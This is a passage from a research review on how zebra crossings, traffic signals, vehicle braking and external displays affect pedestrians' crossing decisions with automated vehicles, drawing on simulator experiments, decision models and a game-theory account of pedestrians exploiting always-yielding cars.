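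Madigan and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that such signals help most where it is unclear who should go first. This fits the finding that pedestrians use explicit signals late and in doubtful situations. But the timing of the light may also explain the result. It came on only after the AV had stopped at the junction, when some people at the zebra crossing had already set off, so it could not have sped up their decision to cross. Repeating the experiment with the light coming on as soon as the AV begins to brake would help distinguish between the two explanations.

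Nobody had told the participants what the light meant, and many never worked it out. Ten of the 31 interviewees thought it meant they should go, nine thought it meant the vehicle was yielding or about to stop, and ten were completely unsure.

A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. Cui and Oca (2025), in *The Impact of External Human-Machine Interfaces on Pedestrian Crossing Intention*, showed 60 adults videos of AVs approaching with or without a display signalling that they would yield. The display affected people's willingness to cross, especially at a zebra crossing. With the display on, people's attitudes and their sense of what others would approve of were key factors in whether they intended to cross there.

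The results may conflict because the methods differed. Cui and Oca's participants reported an intention after watching a video, whereas those in Leeds walked. The Leeds light was also a glow that was not explained to participants, while Cui and Oca used a yield signal. The walking experiment deserves more weight as evidence of what people do at a kerb, but the interaction it found between zebra and light was modest and comes from a single sample. Designing AVs on the assumption that displays are useless at zebra crossings would therefore be rash.

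### What a zebra is worth in seconds

Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues (2019), in *Studying pedestrians' crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality*, measured how a zebra crossing, the time gap and the vehicle's speed affected decisions to cross. At Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, they showed 55 people, mostly students, 360-degree videos in a headset. The viewer seemed to walk up to a campus road, and either an ordinary Volvo or a small driverless-looking shuttle approached at a steady 10 or 20 km/h. The video ended two or four seconds before the vehicle would have reached the crossing point, and the viewer was asked, "Would you cross?" Each person saw 32 combinations. Participants said yes in 55% of all trials.

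The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes (the number of yeses for every no). The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies the odds by 2.44.

| Change in the scene | Coefficient | Odds of a yes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a zebra | 0.89 | 2.44 |
| Shortening the gap from 4 to 2 seconds | −1.21 | 0.30 |
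| Slowing the vehicle from 20 to 10 km/h | −0.94 | 0.39 |
| Replacing the Volvo with the shuttle | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.98 |

The zebra crossing therefore had about three-quarters of the effect of two extra seconds. If the effect of the gap increases roughly evenly between two and four seconds, the crossing had the same effect as about one and a half extra seconds. The coefficient for speed seems to have the wrong sign because, at the same time gap, the slower vehicle was closer. When Nuñez Velasco and colleagues replaced time gap with distance in the model, the effect of speed was no longer significant, and the coefficient for the zebra crossing stayed at 0.89.

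The two-second videos are the most worrying. The road was eight metres wide, and a person walking at a normal pace needs nearly three seconds to clear even the first half. Anyone who says yes at two seconds is either planning to hurry or counting on the vehicle to slow down, which it was not doing in the video. For a typical participant facing a vehicle at 20 km/h, the model implies a 42% chance of a yes without the zebra crossing and 64% with it. However, participants answered from a chair, at no risk, and some who said yes would surely have stayed on the kerb at a real road.

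Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no significant interactions, so the zebra crossing seems to have raised willingness to cross by about the same factor for the shuttle as for the Volvo. This is weak evidence about AVs because only 32 of the 55 participants knew that the shuttle was automated, and a steward was operating it when the researchers filmed.

They also asked participants, after each of the first 11 videos, how easy the crossing would be and whether they felt able to make it. When the model included those ratings, the zebra crossing had no detectable separate effect. This would fit the Leeds interviews if stripes work mainly by making a crossing feel manageable. But participants gave the ratings just after answering yes or no, and people tend to make their reasons match their answers.

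### Crossing to catch a train

Also at Delft, Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020), in *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*, gave 60 volunteers an on-screen avatar that was late for a train. The volunteers pressed a key to send the avatar across a single-lane road while a vehicle approached at 40 km/h, with a gap of three, five or seven seconds. They did one experiment with both AVs and ordinary cars, and a second with only AVs, which showed a green light if they were going to yield and a red one if they were not.

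The second experiment isolates the zebra's effect better, because every gap and light colour occurred equally often with and without a zebra. Participants crossed before the AV stopped in 85.2% of trials with a zebra and 67.2% without. The gap mattered more, as it had in the videos. Participants crossed early in 44.6% of trials with a three-second gap and 97.9% with a seven-second gap, so a zebra could make little difference at seven seconds. The light colour mattered slightly less than the zebra, with early crossings in 83.1% of trials on green and 69.2% on red.

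| Experiment | What counts as going ahead | Without zebra | With zebra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-in simulator, Leeds | Starting to cross while a non-yielding AV slows for the junction | 11.2% | 33% | 3.9 |
| Headset video, Delft | Saying yes at a two-second gap and 20 km/h (worked out from the model) | 42% | 64% | 2.4 |
| On-screen avatar, Delft | Crossing before the AV has stopped | 67.2% | 85.2% | 2.8 |

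The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, since the one for the videos comes from a model that holds the other factors constant and the other two are simple odds ratios. Even so, they agree fairly well for three such different methods. One study can report a gain of 18 percentage points and another 22 without any real disagreement, because the same odds multiplier changes a percentage near 50 much more than one near 0 or 100.

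These three experiments had 153 participants in total, all in Leeds or Delft, and nobody appears to have repeated the walking version since. *Crossing in the dark* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2026) used the Leeds simulator and the same kind of light band again, but it varied age, darkness, speed and braking and did not vary the crossing. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (2026) left out crossing markings because British rules on zebras would "predetermine pedestrian expectations" of the vehicle. That reason assumes zebras have an effect, which is reasonable given the results so far, but there is still little data on how large the effect is.

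### Adding a traffic light

At a marked crosswalk without a signal, pedestrians have to judge whether the vehicle will yield. A traffic light also works only if the vehicle obeys it, but pedestrians seem to doubt that less. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, compared crosswalks with and without a signal. Both conditions had a crosswalk, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a signal but not the effect of the markings.

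Thirty people, nearly all of them students, wore a headset and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried three numbered balls across a two-lane street, one at a time, a task that disguised the researchers' interest in how they crossed. AVs came at 35 mph (56 km/h), usually three seconds apart and sometimes five. Depending on the condition, the AVs drove defensively, normally or aggressively, and the aggressive ones reacted to the pedestrian much later. All of them stopped for a person already on the road, but participants weren't told this.

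After each condition, participants rated their trust in the AVs from 1 to 7. The signal raised trust by an estimated 0.53 points, and aggressive driving lowered it. Driving style affected trust much less when there was a signal. X. Jessie Yang, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles* that pedestrians considered the signal "a higher authority" and expected the cars to stop however aggressively they drove. Every AV in this experiment did obey the red light.

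Jayaraman and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AVs more crossed closer to them, looked at them less while crossing and jaywalked more. They warn of overtrust, meaning more trust than is warranted. The warning is reasonable, but the traffic signal may explain part of the evidence. To predict how closely people crossed, the researchers used the average trust in each condition, and trust was higher where there was a signal. At a red light, AVs wait next to the crosswalk, so people who cross properly pass close in front of them. The signal could also explain why people with more trust waited longer, which was unexpected. The researchers suggest that these people felt less hurried, but they may have been waiting for the light to change.

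### When the vehicle does not stop

Any crossing that makes people more willing to step out carries a risk, because some vehicles will not stop. Engineers have worried about this false sense of security since long before AVs. In a field study cited by Razmi Rad and colleagues, Havard and Willis (2012) found that pedestrians waited less before crossing and walked across more slowly after a road got a marked crosswalk. Both changes make walking more pleasant, but a shorter wait gives pedestrians less time to notice that a vehicle isn't stopping, and a slower walk keeps them in its path longer.

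The avatar experiment provides the clearest demonstration with AVs. In its second part, 14 of the 17 crashes in 720 trials happened at a zebra crossing with a three-second gap. AVs with a green light always stopped, so those 14 almost certainly come from the 60 trials in which an AV with a red light approached a zebra at that gap, a crash rate of nearly one in four. All other combinations together, including the same gap without a zebra, produced three crashes.

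Razmi Rad and colleagues explain that participants believed they had priority on the zebra crossing and did not expect the AV to keep its speed. They hesitated, and by the time they decided to go, the AV was too close. The simulated AV could brake at 10 metres per second squared, so it needed only about six metres to stop from 40 km/h, less than a real car would need.

Participants in this experiment were in no danger, and hurrying to catch a train encouraged them to take risks. The red light was also a poor warning, since only 33 of the 60 participants could correctly explain the two colours afterwards. The crash rate of one in four therefore does not predict how often people would be hit on a real street. These conditions do not explain as easily why the crashes were concentrated at the zebra crossing, because the train, the keyboard and the confusing lights were also present in the other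 trials.

In the first part of the experiment, each participant met an AV at a zebra crossing three times, and it stopped every time. The second part broke this pattern. That makes the test somewhat unfair to the participants, but people would have a similar experience in a city with reliable AVs. Unreliable human drivers keep pedestrians watchful, though they also make them wait. If driverless cars stop at zebra crossings day after day, people will reasonably stop checking, and they will already be in the road on the rare occasion when a car fails to stop.

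A zebra can produce more or fewer dangerous encounters than a plain kerb, depending on how often vehicles fail to yield at each. In Leeds, people were about three times as likely to set off early in front of a non-yielding AV when there was a zebra. If that ratio held elsewhere, a zebra would reduce these encounters only if vehicles failed to yield there less than about a third as often as at a plain kerb. An AV that follows the rules should easily meet this condition, since it might fail to yield at one zebra in a thousand but drive past most people waiting at an unmarked road. Japanese drivers in 2020 could not have met it, because 77% of them did not stop at crosswalks. This calculation does not estimate injuries, since pedestrians in Japan had presumably learned not to behave like the Leeds participants, and most drivers brake for someone in the road even if they had meant to go first.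 It does suggest that pedestrians' extra boldness at zebras is mostly harmless when vehicles reliably yield but dangerous when they don't.

A pedestrian on the kerb can't always tell which kind of vehicle is coming. Following the British advice to wait until traffic has stopped would have prevented all 14 crashes at the zebra crossing, but 85% of the time participants there set off before the AV had stopped. AV programmers should assume that anyone standing at a zebra crossing may step out early, and the vehicle should therefore approach slowly enough to stop if they do, as Japanese law already requires of every driver.

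## Whether pedestrians follow the marking or the vehicle

A zebra crossing can lead a pedestrian to cross in two ways. The stripes may make her more willing to step out whatever the car is doing, or they may make the driver brake, and she crosses because she sees the car slow down. Both effects can occur on a real street, but the scripted experiments in Leeds and Delft measured only the first, because their vehicles behaved the same way with or without stripes.

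Engineers can control how an automated vehicle (AV) brakes, but not how pedestrians interpret crosswalk markings. If pedestrians mainly follow the vehicle, an AV that brakes clearly can let them cross on any road. If they mainly follow the marking, some will step out in front of an AV that has not detected them.

### A driver and a pedestrian, both late

Studying the effects of the marking and the vehicle together requires a driver who can react to the pedestrian. Researchers at Leeds therefore linked their walk-in projection room to a driving simulator, a car cab inside a moving dome, so that a driver and a pedestrian could meet in the same virtual street. They tested 32 such pairs. *Who goes first?* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) both analyse these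 trials, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

The driver did laps of a two-lane urban road with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit while the pedestrian stood out of sight behind a bus stop. When the car was three, four, five, six or seven seconds away, a beep that only the pedestrian could hear was the signal to walk up to the kerb. The two could then see each other, and the pedestrian could cross one 4.5-metre lane to an island in the middle. Half of the encounters were at a zebra crossing and half were at a stretch of road without one. Each pair met 40 times, four times for each combination of time gap and location. One recording failed, which left 1,279 trials.

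The researchers asked the driver and the pedestrian to imagine that they were late for an important meeting and wanted to avoid delay but stay safe. According to Kalantari and colleagues, the researchers also reminded both that pedestrians have the right of way at zebra crossings, but Yang and colleagues mention the reminder only for drivers. If pedestrians got the reminder too, the zebra crossing probably influenced them more than it would on an ordinary walk.

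The driver and pedestrian could not see each other's faces, so they communicated only through movement. The driver saw the pedestrian as a cluster of pink spheres that moved with her body. The pedestrian saw a car with nobody at the wheel, although she knew that a person was driving it. No pair collided, and in fewer than 1% of trials the pedestrian stepped out so late that the driver had to brake harshly or swerve.

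Some evidence suggests that people behave naturally in such a set-up. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* compared simulated encounters between linked drivers and pedestrians with observations at similar places in the same British city, and found similar nonverbal communication in both. It describes this as good relative validity, meaning that patterns carry over to the street even if exact percentages may not.

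### Three seconds' worth of stripes

Pedestrians went first in 836 of the trials. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the outcomes, and its first version comes down to one line:

log-odds of the pedestrian going first = −10.08 + 5.53 × zebra + 1.86 × gap

"Zebra" is 1 if there is a crossing and 0 if not, and the gap is in seconds. The full model has a third term, for how often the pair had met in that situation before, but its effect was close to zero. For a woman with a car four seconds away and no crossing, the sum is −10.08 + 7.44 = −2.64, giving a probability of about 7%. A zebra raises the sum to 2.89 and the probability to about 95%.

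| Time gap | Pedestrian goes first, no zebra | Pedestrian goes first, zebra |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1% | 74% |
| 4 s | 7% | 95% |
| 5 s | 31% | 99% |
| 6 s | 75% | Over 99% |
| 7 s | 95% | Over 99% |

*Worked out from the first model of Yang and colleagues for a typical participant.*

Without a zebra crossing, the pedestrian is as likely to go first as not when the gap is 5.4 seconds (10.08 ÷ 1.86). With one, that gap falls to 2.4 seconds, a reduction of about three seconds. Kalantari and colleagues used a slightly different model that included personality scores and waiting time, and their coefficients give a reduction of 2.7 seconds.

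These percentages describe a typical pedestrian. Some pedestrians are bolder than others, so the average across all of them rises less steeply than the curve for a typical one. Without a zebra crossing, pedestrians went first in a little over 80% of trials at seven seconds, compared with 95% for a typical pedestrian.

Pedestrians in this experiment counted as going first even if they stood at the kerb until the driver had nearly stopped, and at short gaps many did. The result therefore doesn't show that people at a zebra step out in front of a car 2.4 seconds away. It also differs from the Delft result, because the zebra in those videos could affect pedestrians only directly, not through a driver's response, and its effect was about a second and a half. The driver's response may account for roughly the extra second and a half in Leeds, though the reminder about priority, the faster traffic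 and the different participants could explain some of it.

The zebra's effect is better compared in seconds of gap than in odds, because the odds multipliers were generally larger in the linked simulators in Leeds than in the videos. The zebra multiplied the odds of crossing by about 250 in the simulators and by 2.4 in the videos, but each additional second of gap also multiplied the odds by 6.4 in the simulators and only about 1.8 in the videos.

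Surprisingly, among pedestrians who went first, those at a zebra crossing started about 0.15 seconds later than those without one. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that drivers and pedestrians who were both in a hurry got into brief standoffs at the zebra, with the driver slowing a little and the pedestrian hesitating. Selection may explain the delay just as well. When the gap was short and there was no zebra, only pedestrians who set off at once could go first, so the average excluded slower ones. At a zebra, slower pedestrians could wait for the driver to brake and still go first, so the average included them.

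### Does the driver's braking explain it?

Drivers slowed more at the zebra crossing, with an average deceleration of 0.68 m/s², compared with 0.18 m/s² without it. Hardly any drivers braked moderately, though. At a three-second gap, they either kept going, decelerating at only about 0.05 m/s², or braked at about 3.6 m/s², which is roughly what it takes to stop from 30 mph in the distance left after a one-second reaction. A pedestrian who watched for a moment could therefore usually tell whether a driver was stopping.

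In their second model, Yang and colleagues added the driver's average deceleration, the car's distance from the pedestrian when braking peaked, and its sideways position in the lane. With these additions, the measured factors explained 83% of the variation, up from 70%. The coefficient for the zebra fell from 5.53 to −3.53 and was no longer statistically significant. Yang and colleagues concluded that the driver's response "supersedes any infrastructure-based cues". Yang (2024) repeats that motion cues surpass the zebra in *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study.

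The second model doesn't support that conclusion, because it also includes an interaction between zebra and gap, which lets the effect of the stripes change with the time available. The effect of the zebra is therefore −3.53 + 1.95 × gap. The −3.53 alone is the effect at a gap of zero seconds, when the car is already on the crossing, and nobody in the experiment faced a gap shorter than three seconds. At three seconds the estimated effect is +2.32, which multiplies the odds by about 10. At four seconds it is +4.27, which multiplies them by about 70.

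This reading would be wrong if Yang and colleagues had centred the gap by subtracting the five-second average, so that zero stood for a typical gap. They don't say whether they did, but the intercepts show that they almost certainly did not. If they had, the first model's intercept of −10.08 would mean that about one pedestrian in 24,000 went first at a typical gap without a zebra. But at least 196 of roughly 640 went first without one, since 836 went first in total and no more than 640 of those trials can have been at a zebra.

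The estimates for gaps above four seconds are best ignored, because every pedestrian at a zebra went first when the gap was five seconds or more, and a logistic regression can push the odds up almost without limit when the outcome never varies. The published table also lacks the information needed to calculate margins of error for the estimates at three and four seconds. Kalantari (2023) published the trial data in *Data for Who goes first?*, so anyone can refit the model with the gap centred to estimate the zebra's effect and its margin of error.

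The researchers randomised which encounters had a zebra and how long the gap was, so the combined effect of about three seconds is causal. They did not randomise when drivers braked, and refitting the model would not fix that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pedestrians may have caused some of the braking, for example by stepping into the road. Their analysis stops recording the driver's behaviour once the pedestrian starts to cross, which guards against the most obvious case. But a driver can also brake for a pedestrian who strides up to the kerb and leans forward. The pedestrian's determination would then cause both the braking and the crossing, and the model would wrongly attribute the crossing to the braking.

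Average deceleration depends partly on what the pedestrian did, because the driver's data ended when she set off or, if she waited, when the car had passed. A driver who slowed, saw her hesitate and sped up again would have an average near zero, while one who slowed just as much for a bolder pedestrian would have a high one. The distance at peak braking is affected in the same way. Yang and colleagues report that many pedestrians crossed after "soft and early" braking, with a deceleration of about 0.18 and a peak about 72 metres away. A car at 30 mph takes more than five seconds to cover that distance, so those pedestrians had probably just taken a long gap when the driver had barely lifted off the accelerator.

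Judging by the coefficients, both routes seem to matter. A zebra added 0.50 to the average deceleration, and each unit of deceleration added about 3.5 to the log-odds, so the braking route contributes around 1.75. That is less than the estimated direct effect at either three or four seconds. This calculation is rough and understates the braking route at short gaps, where drivers braked hardest. But it gives no reason to think the direct route is negligible, and the scripted experiments show that it exists.

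Linked simulators could separate the crosswalk's direct effect on pedestrians from its indirect effect through the driver's behavior, because each participant sees a separately drawn version of the street. Researchers could show the crosswalk only to the pedestrian in some trials and only to the driver in others.

### The decision as a choice between gaps

Anyone who wants to predict crossings, or to program a simulated pedestrian, has to put the marking somewhere in a formula. The simplest kind is a gap-acceptance model, which gives the probability that a pedestrian takes a particular gap:

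p = 1 / (1 + e^−V)

In Yang and colleagues' first model, V is a score that adds up the reasons for crossing, and a zebra crossing adds a constant to it. This shifts the whole curve of crossing probability against time gap towards shorter gaps without changing its slope, so the effect can be expressed in seconds.

Since people don't perceive time gaps directly, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, base V on looming, the rate at which the car's image grows in the pedestrian's eye. For a car of width w at distance Z and speed v, the rate is

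wv / (Z² + w²/4)

When a car 1.95 metres wide is four seconds away, its visual angle grows by 0.015 radians per second at 30 km/h but by only 0.009 at 50 km/h. Because this growth is slower for the faster car, the formula reproduces pedestrians' bias towards crossing in front of faster vehicles.

Tian and colleagues add two rules for a stream of traffic. Pedestrians are less willing to take a gap if the approaching car looms at least as much as one they have already let pass, or if the next gap looks safer. A separate formula gives the delay before pedestrians set off, which tends to be short and consistent when the threat is strong. The model is for uncontrolled crossings and has no term for a marking. One could add a marking as another constant in V, but that would assume its effect is the same whatever the car is doing.

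### Evidence that builds up

Gap-acceptance models cope badly with a car that brakes. Drift-diffusion models, which psychologists developed for simple laboratory choices, follow the decision as it forms. They assume that noisy evidence accumulates in the pedestrian's mind until it reaches a threshold, and that she then goes. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, write the process as

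dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + noise

A is the evidence in favour of crossing, α makes old evidence fade, and s(t) is what the pedestrian sees at time t. She steps out when A passes the threshold. Because of the noise, her starting time varies even when the same car approaches in the same way.

The input s(t) depends on a "generalised" time to arrival, which corrects the plain time gap τ for other things she can see:

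T = τ + β₁(D/v′ − τ) + β₂(τ̇ + 1) + β₃H

The first correction is for distance. D is the car's distance from the pedestrian, and v′ is the speed the pedestrian expects, which Pekkanen and colleagues set at 50 km/h. A car 33 metres away at 30 km/h has a time gap of four seconds, but at the expected speed it would arrive in 2.4 seconds, so the correction makes the pedestrian more cautious. The last term is for an eHMI, and H is 1 when the eHMI is on.

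The middle correction represents braking. τ̇ is the rate at which the time gap changes. If the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by one second every second, so τ̇ is −1 and the correction is zero. If the car brakes just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, τ̇ + 1 is 0.5. If the car will stop short of her, τ̇ + 1 is higher. Finally, the model compares T with a critical value. Evidence builds when T is above that value and falls when T is below it, and the model limits how fast either can happen.

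The model was developed to explain a pattern that averages hide. In *At the Zebra Crossing* (Giles, Markkula and colleagues, 2019), 20 people wearing headsets each watched a car approach in 16 different ways and pressed a button when they would cross. When the car braked to a stop, many pressed early, others waited until it had nearly or completely stopped, and few pressed in between. In the model, evidence that it is safe to cross builds at first because the gap is still long enough. It falls when the car is close and has not yet clearly yielded, and builds again only once the car has almost stopped.

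Giles and colleagues also tested whether pedestrians judge separately whether they have time to cross and whether the vehicle is stopping for them before deciding to go. A model with these separate judgments fitted worse than two simpler models that combined the cues. The researchers suspected that their fitting method had not found the best settings for the model, so the question stayed open.

These papers can't be used to isolate the effect of a zebra crossing. Every trial by Giles and colleagues included one, and Pekkanen and colleagues reused those trials for the first of their two studies. The fitted threshold and critical value therefore already include any effect of the markings. Applying those values to an unmarked road would probably overestimate the number of early crossings.

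The equations do show where a marking could act, and the possibilities have different consequences:

| What the stripes might change | What one would then see |
|---|---|
| The evidence she starts with | More very early starts, with the effect fading the longer she watches |
| The threshold | Faster decisions generally, and more mistakes |
| The critical time to arrival | The same effect as a few extra seconds of gap |
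| The weight she gives to braking (β₂) | No effect unless the car slows down |

The explanation in the last row, that people at a zebra read any slowing as yielding, would fit the early starts at the virtual crossroads in Leeds. It can't be the only explanation, because the vehicles in the Delft videos never slowed and the zebra still made people more willing to cross. Starting times could help to distinguish between the other three explanations. *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing* (Ma, Yan and Ma, 2026) used drift-diffusion models to analyse how mental load affects crossing decisions and tested them against recordings of brain activity. The same approach would work for zebra stripes, given an experiment that varied them.

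### Simulated pedestrians for testing AVs

Companies test AV software in simulators, many of which use simple scripts to control when pedestrians cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Every 0.3 seconds, the simulated pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. It gains 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 if a car hits it, and loses a little for every moment that passes. It also has human limits, such as noisy vision and a delay before its legs move.

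After training, the model reproduced ten patterns from studies of real pedestrians, including hesitation in dense traffic, retreats to the kerb and the bias towards gaps in front of faster cars. Another was impatience, where pedestrians who have waited accept gaps they would have refused at first. The evidence for that pattern is mixed. In the linked simulators at Leeds, pedestrians who had waited longer were less likely to go first, although Kalantari and colleagues measured waiting as the time since the previous crossing, and pedestrians spent little of that time looking for a gap.

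In this model, a marking can influence the simulated pedestrian only through what the vehicles do, because the inputs include the length of the crosswalk and the number of lanes but not who has the right of way or what colour the traffic light is. Its developers trained it only at marked crosswalks, with no unmarked roads for comparison, and switched off yielding to pedestrians so that it could not rely on cars to let it pass. When they later trained it further in slower, sparser traffic that yielded more, it crossed more directly.

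That is a sensible way to produce a pedestrian who copes with dangerous traffic, but an AV tested with such pedestrians will not encounter someone who steps out because she expects the car to stop at a zebra crossing. Nearly all the crashes in the Delft experiment with the avatar happened in that situation. Adding the marking to the simulated pedestrians' inputs, and training them in traffic that yields more often at crossings than elsewhere, would let them learn this habit.

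The AV's behavior needs to be realistic too. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) tests the CARLA simulator's standard pedestrian and a human-like one with two kinds of vehicle. One has a basic controller that makes no decisions about pedestrians, and the other runs Autoware, an open-source driving system that detects the pedestrian and replans. Each side can respond to the other, as the human pairs did in Leeds, only when the vehicle runs Autoware. The vehicle approaches at 30 km/h on an empty straight road. One measure is the time between one party leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it.

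### What carries over from human drivers

Pedestrians seem to interpret a car's movement in much the same way whether a person or a program controls it. In *A distributed simulation study to investigate pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions and head movements*, Lyu, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested 25 pedestrians on a single-lane road without a crossing. A human driver controlled the approaching car in half of the trials and a program controlled it in the rest, and each yielded half the time. Pedestrians crossed about equally often under both conditions and turned their heads in similar ways. Because they could not see a driver in either condition, the experiment tested whether programmed braking works as a signal, but not whether people behave differently when they know that a car is driving itself.

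The direct effect of crosswalk stripes probably also holds when the vehicle is automated, at least at first, because pedestrians already have expectations about crossings. The Delft comparison of a shuttle with an ordinary car weakly supports this.

Crosswalks affect pedestrians partly through how drivers respond to them, and this is where AVs could differ most. The drivers in Leeds were in a hurry, and at the shortest gaps some of them went first at a zebra despite the reminder. An AV can yield there every time, as long as it detects the pedestrian and has room to stop. It still has to show early enough that it is yielding. Yang and colleagues found that late, soft braking often ended with the car going first, and an AV that slows as gently as possible for its passengers' comfort could easily brake this way. The pedestrian would wait for a clearer sign and still be on the kerb when the car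 stopped.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that AVs could copy how human drivers position their cars. Drivers kept farther from the kerb when they went first than when they let the pedestrian go (an average of 24 centimetres against 15). But according to the second model's coefficients, that nine-centimetre difference changes the odds of crossing by only about 12%, whereas the difference in average deceleration between the same two groups of trials changes them about 27-fold. Even allowing for the flaws in the study's braking measurements, AV designers would do better to work on when and how firmly the vehicle slows down.

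## Roads without a crossing: who goes first, and what signals on the vehicle add

On an unmarked road the vehicle usually has priority, but drivers in slow traffic often let pedestrians cross. The pedestrian edges off the kerb, the driver slows down, and one of them goes first. Unmarked corners work much the same way in practice, even where the law gives the pedestrian priority. An AV changes this negotiation because software has largely determined the vehicle's behaviour in advance.

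### Crosswalk chicken

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball treats the encounter between a pedestrian and an automated vehicle as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He had outlined the argument for planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Şahin, Hemesath and Boll assign the game illustrative payoffs in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (2022). For either side, a short wait scores −1 and going first scores +1, while a crash scores −1,000 for the pedestrian and −100 for the vehicle.

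| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −1, vehicle −1 | Pedestrian −1, vehicle +1 |
| Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian +1, vehicle −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, vehicle −100 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its choice alone: the pedestrian crosses and the vehicle yields, or the pedestrian waits and the vehicle drives on. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs. The stripes at a zebra crossing can determine who goes first, but on an unmarked road it depends on custom, which favours the vehicle partly because the pedestrian has much more to lose in a collision.

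Her choice depends on p, the probability that the vehicle will stop if she steps out. Waiting is worth −1 whatever the vehicle does. Walking is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1,000)

which is better than −1 only if p is above 999/1,001, or about 99.8%. She should wait if one vehicle in 400 would fail to stop, and go if only one in 600 would. The exact threshold means little, because the numbers are invented. If being hit is a million times as bad as a short wait, she should go only if fewer than one vehicle in 500,000 would fail to stop. With any plausible numbers, though, a small chance of a drunk or distracted driver is enough to keep her on the kerb.

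If the pedestrian knows that an AV will always stop, p is 1 and crossing has a higher payoff than waiting. Once she is in the road, the AV loses 1 by yielding and 100 by driving on. A human driver can win at chicken by seeming reckless enough to drive on, but a company can't credibly advertise a reckless car. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gave way to a human driver but went first when he substituted a self-driving car, even in the middle of a block. He adds that the car must have enough distance to see her and brake.

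This calculation leaves out the law, which is why the pedestrian gains priority in practice even where she has no legal right of way. The law can be included as an expected penalty for crossing. If an AV always stops, she gains 2 units more by walking than by waiting, so a fine deters her only if its size in those units, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds 2. If a ticket is as unpleasant as 100 short waits, the police would have to catch more than one jaywalker in 50. California has instead relaxed its enforcement.

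Millard-Ball therefore expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. He thinks cities could either protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing in pavements and policing jaywalkers, or accept the change and give more streets over to pedestrians.

### Who is driving, and who is watching

The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves. Millard-Ball acknowledges this, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While AVs share the road with ordinary cars, pedestrians who can't tell the two apart may wait until they are sure the car has detected them.

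Suppose we extend the game to a mix of AVs, which always stop, and human drivers, 98% of whom would stop for someone who steps out at a reasonable distance. If the pedestrian can't tell them apart, the overall chance of a car stopping reaches 99.8% only when nine in ten cars are AVs. If she can recognise an AV, she can step out in front of the first one she meets. Şahin and colleagues report that some companies have tested AVs without markings to avoid bullying by other road users, and the game suggests that this should work for a long time.

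The payoff table also leaves out other people. Şahin and colleagues argue that stepping out in front of a car breaks a social rule as well as a traffic rule, and that pedestrians who do it face penalties from bystanders and the police. They expect these penalties to apply equally with AVs and human-driven cars, because they know of no norm that protects only one of them. They therefore disagree with Scientific American, which concluded in describing Millard-Ball's idea that "local customs will be irrelevant" once cars always yield.

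### Pizza, points and a police officer

Şahin and colleagues had 36 people in virtual reality headsets deliver pizza across a street with no signs, lights or crossings. Cars came from the left in two waves, starting at 50 km/h, with a gap of about three seconds between them. Participants could step into that gap, in front of the first car of the second wave, or wait until all the traffic had passed.

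That first car was either an AV, which always stopped once the participant was on the road, or a human-driven car. The human-driven car stopped only if the participant gestured and pressed a button, and then only half the time. The researchers explained these rules in advance. A delivery earned one point, or two if it was fast. In urgent trials, participants could earn the second point only by crossing in front of the car.

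| Condition | Estimated probability of stepping into the gap |
|---|---|
| Human-driven car next | 26% |
| AV next | 73% |
| No time pressure | 35% |
| Bonus only for crossing early | 49% |
| Nobody else in the street | 38% |
| Mother and child waiting | 39% |
| Police officer present | 16% |
| Another pedestrian walking out | 74% |

Millard-Ball's game predicts the difference between 26% and 73%, but those figures cover only decisions that people made before they knew how the human driver would respond. Participants also crossed in front of many human-driven cars after signalling successfully, so in total they crossed in 57% of trials with human-driven cars, compared with 71% of trials with AVs.

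In a second analysis, Şahin and colleagues tried to equalise the risk by comparing AVs with human-driven cars that would stop when asked. The probabilities were then 71% and 72%, and they conclude that people exploit an AV because it is safe to do so, not because it is a machine. That is plausible, but the comparison is weakened because the two groups of trials differ in more than the type of vehicle. It excludes people who stepped out early in front of a human-driven car and includes many who crossed after the driver had already agreed to stop.

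Points don't explain all of the rule-breaking. In trials without time pressure, people who waited earned as many points as people who crossed early, yet by the researchers' model about two in three still stepped out in front of an AV. Perhaps they disliked waiting, or were bored after a dozen similar trials.

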